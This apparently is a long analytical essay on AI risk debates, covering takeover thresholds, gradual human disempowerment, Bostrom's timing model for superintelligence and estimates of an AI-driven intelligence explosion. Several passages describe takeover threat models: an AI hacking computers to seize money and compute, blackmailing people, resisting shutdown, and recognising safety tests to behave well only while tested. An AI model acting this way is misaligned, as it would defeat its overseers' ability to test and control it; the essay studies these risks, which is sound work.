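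Timothy B. Lee makes a related objection to Plan A, that even a superintelligence would not be nearly all-powerful. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between the two sides, and Zvi, on the other side, admits that he has not found an argument that persuades people like Lee. Lee is right that intelligence has limits, since some problems depend on information nobody has or on physical work that takes time. But to take over, an AI would only have to be stronger than the people and machines defending against it.

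### Doubts about language models

Other sceptics doubt that today's methods can produce such an AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, September 2026). Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence may be impossible and is in any case many key innovations away. He dismisses the idea that AI will make those innovations itself, calling it a story that Silicon Valley futurists have told since the 1960s.

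Both men still make these claims after a year of rapid progress. If they are right, superintelligence will require new methods, and forecasts that extend current trends are too early. Thresholds could still matter, though, because an AI built in some other way could become able to take over.

A weakness in language models may also matter less once they can use tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that language models are at best mediocre at chess, but that a model with internet access could download a chess program and play better than any human.

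### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. People influence these systems by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need their work. That last source of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human work. If AI removed the need for it, people could lose most of their influence even if every AI did what its owner asked.

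In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster competitors. Workers might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace.

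Early signs could be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Even afterwards, people might live comfortably on government payments or investments while AI systems made a growing share of the economy's decisions. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities. Owning capital might not protect people for long. England's landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite an enormous head start.

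Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need the public even less. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them and to write laws that few people could understand, and the police could stop protests before they began.

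Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural ideas to organisms that need human hosts. An ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually run out of people to spread it. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other, a harmful ideology could outlive the people it harmed. AI could also test huge numbers of messages to find the ones people can't resist.

They see a small, early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became part of later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like it. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted even though people had not set out to preserve it.

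### Why the losses could reinforce each other

Using one of these institutions to correct another could create new risks or meet resistance. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. They would lose economic influence and be more exposed to whatever the government chose to do. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken regulation, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

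Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major decisions companies leave to AI, requiring human oversight of important ones, and taxing AI revenue. They regard limits on AI as temporary because countries that adopt them could fall behind those that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would prevent stronger AI from replacing more people, but it would leave current models in use, so it might only slow the losses.

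*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single defining event. Someone who estimates P(doom) by asking when AI could take over, and whether it would, might therefore leave out this risk, which could be large. Kulveit and colleagues quote AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave an additional 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. His scenario still begins with a capability threshold, the arrival of AGI, but people would then have years to change course.

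Those years are one reason to doubt such a high figure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could break that assumption. Companies would lose customers, which would reduce the money available for AI development, and angry voters could elect governments that restricted AI while elections still mattered.

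Whether anyone acts in time depends partly on how competition affects human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep it because mistakes are expensive, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to drop it because it slows them down. Both could be right about different harms. A hospital that lets an AI treat patients unsupervised may have to pay for the AI's mistakes, but no company has to pay when its decisions, combined with those of thousands of others, reduce the public's influence. The normal-technology view therefore gives better grounds for expecting companies to prevent accidents than to prevent gradual disempowerment.

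### Uneven abilities

Redwood Research describes a hypothetical AI that might be very good at breaking into computers but very bad at running anything. It would fail most definitions of AGI, so a government waiting for AGI would see no reason to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to stay uneven, and they think AI will transform some kinds of work long before it matches people at everything. Redwood's example supports their claim that AGI is a poor milestone to watch for.

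The distinction between capability and power also has a weakness, because an AI that could break into almost any computer could take money, accounts and computing power that nobody had given it. Permissions would restrain it only if defenders could make them secure. Defenders could use similar AI to find and repair security flaws first, but people's control would then depend on whether attack or defence improved faster.

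Hacking alone would probably not be enough for a takeover. The AI would also have to keep power stations and data centres running and withstand attempts to shut it down. Its opponents could look for its blind spots. In 2023 a strong amateur repeatedly beat one of the best Go programs with a simple trick it failed to recognise. But an AI might make up for its weaknesses by paying or blackmailing people to do what it could not.

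Defenders of thresholds can reply that it does not matter which abilities make a takeover possible. One AI might take over mainly by hacking and another by designing weapons, but each would cross a threshold when its combined abilities became enough to overcome the defences against it.

This reply is right, but such a threshold is less useful for planning because it has no fixed place on a scale of general ability and moves whenever the defences change. It also makes Carlsmith's "sweet spot" less certain, because AI might become able to take over through hacking while still poor at research.

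In a gradual disempowerment scenario, workers would keep some bargaining power for as long as companies needed them for something AI did badly. This unevenness in AI's abilities might protect people less as citizens, because a government that could automate surveillance and policing would need less public cooperation even if AI were still bad at most jobs. People could therefore lose political influence while their wages were still rising.

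Gradual disempowerment may have thresholds of its own. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to look for tipping points beyond which people could no longer recover their influence. A country might reach one when its government can fund itself and keep order without most of its citizens. Whether a government could do so would depend on the country's laws and sources of revenue as well as its AI, so the same model could push one country past the tipping point and leave another well short of it.

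## The case for reaching AGI soon and delaying little

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and any plan that delays superintelligence also delays the cures it might bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait if they count these deaths against waiting. Under many assumptions, his answer is a few years at most. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal heart disease, where waiting might bring a better surgeon but the patient might die first.

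Bostrom takes the danger from AI seriously, and his calculations cover risks as high as 99%. But he counts only the interests of people alive today. He also treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds, and he uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" without defining them precisely.

### The break-even risk

In the simplest version, people must either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

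(1 − p) × life expectancy with superintelligence > life expectancy without it

For life expectancy without superintelligence, Bostrom uses 40 more years. This is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. For life expectancy with superintelligence, he assumes that medicine would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, so the condition becomes:

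(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But the figure holds only if superintelligence eliminates ageing for everyone alive.

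### How long to wait

People could also launch later, once safety research has lowered the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a constant rate until the launch and at a much lower rate after a successful one. Meanwhile, the risk of a fatal launch falls by the same proportion each year. The best time to launch is when the safety gained by waiting any longer would no longer make up for the deaths in the meantime:

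best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. The annual death rates before and after launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months for an initial risk of 20% and 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50%.

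Faster safety progress can make the best delay longer or shorter. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If it falls by 90% a year, the best delay is only 1.7 years, because researchers soon finish most of the safety work.

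Bostrom adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts later years by 3% annually. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, so in one version he assumes it is twice as good. People may also be averse to risk. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, so he lets each extra year add less value than the one before.

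Each row of the table adds an assumption to the row above, and the delays assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom does not list the break-even figures after the first, but they follow from his formulas.

| What the model counts | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk | Best delay from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
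| Plus a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting alone more than halves the break-even risk, because at 3% a year a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 undiscounted years. The best delays change by less than five years, which supports Bostrom's view that his general pattern is robust.

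However, his constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. In the model, about 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are still decades from old age. Putting 0.75% into the formula lengthens the eight-month delay to about 11 years. The correct delay would be slightly shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but still far longer than eight months.

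The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that everyone would have after a successful launch in the model, so she loses very little by waiting a few years. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the people who are worst off, it should generally launch sooner.

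### Moving fast to AGI, then pausing

The basic model assumes that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety research advances steadily. Bostrom's fuller model separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it fully. Once AGI exists, researchers no longer have to guess what it will be like. They can study the system itself, test it under restrictions and use it for safety research. Carlsmith makes a similar case for pausing in the usable range.

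Bostrom assumes that once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and then 25% a year for another year, which together cut it almost in half. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. At 5% a year, those five years remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk, so the best pause often ends when the fast progress ends. In one scenario, where AGI is ten years away, the best pause is 1.3 years for every initial risk he tries from 50% to 99%.

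Rapid safety progress after AGI is also a reason to get there quickly. Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk, AGI is five years away, and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. If people could speed up AGI as much as they liked, the best strategy in the model would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26%. Taking the full five years and then pausing would lower it to about 20%, but in the model, five more years of ordinary deaths and delayed benefits outweigh that reduction of six percentage points.

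The 1.3-year pause comes directly from his assumption about how long fast progress would last. He has no measurements of how quickly people could make a finished AGI safer, and if the fast period lasted three years, the best pause would often be longer. The model gives a good reason to pause while researchers are learning quickly, but it can't be used to predict how long that will last.

In another version, people test the AI during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch. The chance that the AI fails a test equals its current risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails repeatedly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If a dangerous AI could recognise the tests and behave well during them, testing would not work, and people might launch the AI sooner because it kept passing.

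### Accumulated hardware

Another argument against delay, separate from how many people die while waiting, is that AI could improve very suddenly afterward. If governments stop companies from training more capable AI but chip production continues, developers will have far more computing power when the pause ends. Researchers call this build-up a compute overhang, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire.

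If a pause lasted five years while the world's computing power doubled annually, developers would end up with 32 times as much. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers could do nearly 8,000 times as much with their chips as before the pause. Without a pause, AI might become just as capable over those five years, but people would have time to learn from the weaker systems along the way. In Bostrom's most extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds it.

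Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the overhang argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He wrote that reaching AGI sooner would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would probably make takeoff slower, because the overhang would be smaller. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

The data-centre build-out since then fits this argument badly. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. A company that wanted AGI to arrive before the world had too much computing power would have a reason to slow the growth of that power, but OpenAI was helping to speed it up.

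Altman's defenders could reply that companies use new chips as soon as they get them, so capability rises gradually and no stock of unused chips builds up. That is fair as long as development continues, but chips already in use can still contribute to a sudden takeoff. A company that built an AI able to do its own research could move chips from serving customers to running millions of copies of that AI.

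The overhang argument is strongest against a long pause that restricts training but not chip production. Even then, companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them to build better AI. Limits on the chip supply, like those in Plan A*, would prevent much of the hardware build-up, whereas *AI 2040: Plan A* deliberately lets computing power grow. A pause of about a year, like the one Bostrom favours, would give hardware much less time to accumulate.

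### Future generations and the wish that the world should not end

Counting future generations could completely change the best date for reaching AGI, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long people would delay the launch if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make it safer for later generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. If they gave up half their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case he considered. The case for hurrying therefore depends on people giving up almost nothing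 for later generations, though his calculation does not show how much they would actually give up.

Other readers disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One pointed out that earlier generations, using the same reasoning, might have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Another replied that people are having fewer children and that politics is mostly about the living. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. But he says he sees the existing-people view as only one part of a more complicated ethical view. This is a reasonable defence of doing the analysis, but not of using it alone to choose a launch date.

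Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the model leaves out much of what living people want. They may want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes, but he thinks concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He would address the wish for the world not to end in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has set aside and may never write.

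That leaves a gap even if only existing people count, because existing people have this wish. The wish also has no obvious counterpart on the other side. An elderly person who would gain centuries of life from a successful launch might still refuse to risk everyone else's future to get them.

Some readers would rather save existing people through anti-ageing medicine or cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but notes that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that anti-ageing research has been slow. In one of his scenarios with an 80% initial risk, the best pause is 2.2 years. If medicine lowered the death rate before launch to 1 in 1,400, it would be 7.4 years, or 22.2 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Anyone who expects such medicine to arrive without superintelligence therefore also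 has a selfish reason to wait.

### Accepting a large risk

The remaining risk can be very high even after the best delay. With all three complications, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8.4 years, and launching then carries a 21% chance of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is almost 32 years, and the chance is still 58%.

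One reader compared a launch that has a 20% chance of killing everyone with a plan to kill 20% of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. The two are equally good in the model when only expected years of life count. Most people would find the certain killing horrifying, even though it would leave survivors who could rebuild and a failed launch would not.

Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He also said that the 97% figure shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable.

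His moral distinction is weaker if someone deliberately launches an AI they believe has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. A patient can also refuse a dangerous operation, but most people would have no say in a launch. Kulveit makes a similar objection to the surgery comparison. Bostrom answers that people can study the costs and benefits without settling who should decide, and that the actual decision process will probably not be fully legitimate anyway. That may be true, but it also means the people who choose the date may have very different interests from those who bear the risk.

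### Whether people could pause at AGI

Bostrom considers three ways to pause. The leading company could use up its lead, a government could impose a halt, or several countries could agree to one. He finds the first option relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he thinks any company's lead is only a few months, much shorter than the 1.3-year pause in many of his results.

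A longer pause would therefore usually need government involvement. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. He is more worried about a lasting international ban, which could become permanent or lead to a global authoritarian system. A national halt that exempted military projects could move the most dangerous work out of public view.

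To get the benefit Bostrom describes, a company would have to restrict its own use of the AGI as well as delay its public release, and give safety researchers enough time and computing power to study it. A company that only delayed release could still use the AGI to build something more capable.

Competition also gives companies strong reasons to reach AGI quickly, and the same reasons make it hard for them to pause once they get there. This makes the first half of Bostrom's advice easier to follow than the second. In the example with a 50% initial risk and AGI five years away, people who rushed to AGI and launched without pausing would face the full 50% risk instead of 26%. If they knew in advance that they could not pause, taking the full five years would be better under his formulas.

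## How long the interval between AGI and superintelligence may last

Pausing between AGI and superintelligence, as Bostrom recommends, is much harder if the interval is a few weeks than if it is several years. The other positions also depend on its length. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research because it expects superintelligence to follow quickly. If the interval lasted ten years, governments could wait for clearer evidence of danger. Supporters of holding at expert-level AI need enough time to notice that AI has reached that level and to use it for safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt over decades, which would be impossible if the interval lasted a few months. Such a short interval could also end before people had lost much influence in the gradual way that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

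The main reason to expect a short interval is that AI could improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that fully builds its own successors could bring enormous good but might also increase the risk of people losing control. The main reason to expect a longer interval is that improvements usually get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

### The feedback loop

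Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They begin with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

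Suppose each AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the number of AIs from one to two. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and the resulting four AIs need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need to write only three papers, which takes a month and a half, and progress keeps speeding up. Eth and Davidson call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

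They use the letter r for the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. A software doubling here means any improvement that lets the same chips do twice as much useful thinking. To get one, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The AI workforce has doubled since the last one, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

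Each doubling takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32 times better) | Ten doublings (1,024 times better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 98 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 16 months | 25 months |

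Over five doublings, the highest and lowest values of r give results about a year apart. Over ten, the gap is six years.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and they guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. A company that has just trained a leading model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the number to reach millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

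If the first doubling takes one month, software can improve very quickly even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI was already improving by roughly this much each year, counting better chips and higher spending as well as software, but by this point AI would be able to do all AI research. AI could therefore get far past human level even if the feedback loop eventually fizzles out.

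### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, whose central estimate for image recognition is 1.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits), 1.6 for AI that learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

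Most of these estimates of r are above 1, but the data are weak. Epoch's range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take one year at the top of that range and just over eight years at the bottom. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in their ability. It also measured the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems, whereas the toy example depends on the computing power needed to run AI. For language models, the kind of AI most likely to automate research, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary analysis, which suggested that r was at least as high.

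*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure. It assumes that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. Another estimate it lists has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. No one can yet tell from these numbers whether a fully automated loop would speed up or slow down.

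Even if r were known exactly, the length of takeoff would still be uncertain, because nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, or how many are possible. To estimate the limits of software, Davidson and his colleague Thomas Houlden interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In the comments under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of them agreed it was fair to say that the uncertainty was much wider than their simulations allowed. A wider range would make a very dramatic explosion more likely, but also leave more room for an early limit.

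### Experiments, training and chips

AIs doing research would have to share a limited supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. A million AIs could think of far more experiments than the company's chips could run. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more. That is true of experiments on small models, but researchers may have to test some ideas on large ones. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments have been inconclusive.

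Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times for small ones. If this pattern is a fixed feature of AI, AI researchers could find better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips. But the pattern might have arisen because companies expected to keep buying chips and so looked for algorithms that suited large runs. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for algorithms that don't depend on larger runs.

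Training also takes time. If r were 3 and the first doubling took a month, the fifth would take less than five days, but training a leading model can take months, so many of the discoveries would have to wait for the next training run. Some improvements, such as better tools or instructions, work on an existing model, and more efficient training would shorten the wait. A takeoff of a few weeks would still require avoiding most of this delay.

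Eth and Davidson hold the number of chips fixed to show what software could do alone. In practice, better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips, which would shorten takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, partly because companies have to build data centres first. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

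### Takeoff in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project models takeoff in two stages. AI first automates coding, which lets a company set up and run experiments faster. AI's research taste then surpasses that of the best human researchers, so the company learns more from each experiment and a shortage of chips slows it less. The project estimates that the best human researchers' taste is about four times as productive as the median researcher's. Much of the takeoff speed in the model comes from AI exceeding that level.

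METR's Thomas Kwa uses his simpler model to forecast the automation of research but not takeoff, because the model leaves out research taste. In his simulations, software progress gradually slows, but AI still becomes at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035. He accepts that takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste made research many times more productive.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. In the earlier version, discoveries improved the AI immediately. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also showed that such a model can easily omit an important delay, and the forecasters admit that theirs may still be missing others.

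Brendan Halstead allows for this by giving a 25% chance that the passage from an automated coder to expert-level AI takes at least six months, whatever the model predicts. He also allows for AI speeding up chip design and production, which the model ignores, by setting a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, all equally likely. Eli Lifland shortens the model's takeoff for a similar reason.

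These forecasters mostly expect a short interval. Kokotajlo's April dates for the automated coder and expert-level AI were about a year apart, and Kwa said the model's fast timelines reach superintelligence by about mid-2031. In many of the futures behind the group's November forecasts, AI goes from superhuman researcher to expert level within months.

### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If AI did 26% of the work and people were the bottleneck on everything else, Kwa's formula would give a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's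 later estimate of 1.9 times is just short of a doubling, although its range extends well above 2.

In the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means AI that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An AI that needs this much help can save researchers a lot of time, but it cannot run the feedback loop by itself.

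The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending is good evidence that researchers find the agents valuable, but it does not show how much the agents speed up research.

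AI has performed less impressively in tests of complete research projects. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Although two papers are a very small sample, the result fits Redwood Research's finding that AI was much better at building software than at choosing research ideas.

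METR tried a task that is easier to score, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and cost roughly $2,500. METR had six AI models start from a recent, highly optimised record and let them spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The AIs made only small contributions.

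A possible explanation is that AI mainly finds the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare it to a robot that helps pick apples but leaves the high ones to people. A company that adopted such an AI would see a burst of progress and then a slowdown. Each new model might find slightly harder improvements, so a series of bursts could look like steady acceleration for some time.

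Progress could also stall because AI improves some parts of training but not others. Suppose training relies on two procedures that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training needs 45% less computing power. Improving that procedure further could never raise the reduction above 50%, so AI would have to start improving the other one.

### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

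Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1

One estimate puts the return to research, r, at 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI ability, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. With r at 1, those points have to roughly double a company's research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

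Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026, which works out to 9% per point, compounded, if the gain is spread evenly over those 16 points. The true average is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerate and because faster engineering does not speed up research by the same amount.

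Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak could easily be wrong. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, less than their own estimate. Their average over 16 points may also understate the effect of the most recent ones, since they believe the effect is growing. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that they do not find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

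The loop could also become strong enough later even if it is too weak now. In Eth and Davidson's example, AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the same doubling in 2026 makes research only about 50% more productive, because people and experiments still limit it. That percentage should rise as AI takes over more of the work.

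METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. This makes a strong feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI development, more likely, but it does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself. AI could have given Anthropic a single large boost, or the company's growing staff and supply of chips could be keeping the pace up. Still, forecasters had not expected so much acceleration so soon. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's figure for Anthropic is already a good part of the way to tripling, though it uses a different measure.

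Acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check, such as improving algorithms. In that case, AI research could speed up enormously years before superintelligence arrived. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but that it could broaden suddenly if, for example, AI discovered a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples.

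A takeoff of a few weeks looks unlikely, mainly because experiments and training take time. An interval of one to three years is consistent with many plausible values of r, and it could be much longer if experiments or data become a firm limit. People planning safety work for the interval can't count on more than a year or two unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI down.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

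The least certain part of the loop is how much extra research a company gets from more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure this. A company could randomly assign similar research teams to an older or a newer model and compare what they achieved over several months. Most existing studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they don't show how much each further gain in AI capability helps.

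A second trial could give teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of computing power. If doubling the researchers barely helped but doubling the computing power helped a lot, millions of AI researchers would add little without more chips. Such a trial would be expensive. As a substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

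Companies would have to repeat these measurements with each new generation of models, because a loop too weak for one generation may be strong enough for the next. They would also have to test the models on long projects that computers can't grade, to find out whether an acceleration was broad. The strongest evidence for a short takeoff would be a result above 1 for several generations in a row, along with equally fast improvement on those projects.

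Outsiders cannot do most of this work because companies have published very little of the necessary data. To estimate r properly, outsiders would need to know how much computing power companies have used to train their models since 2024 and how those companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

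## Whether safety methods that work on weaker AI keep working on stronger AI

A year or two between AGI and superintelligence would help safety researchers only if the methods they develop on weaker AI still work on the stronger AI that follows. One hypothesis is that developers can keep improving their methods by finding and fixing failures as AI becomes more capable. The other is that, however well the methods worked before, they will fail once an AI could win by deceiving the people who oversee it.

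### The continuity assumption

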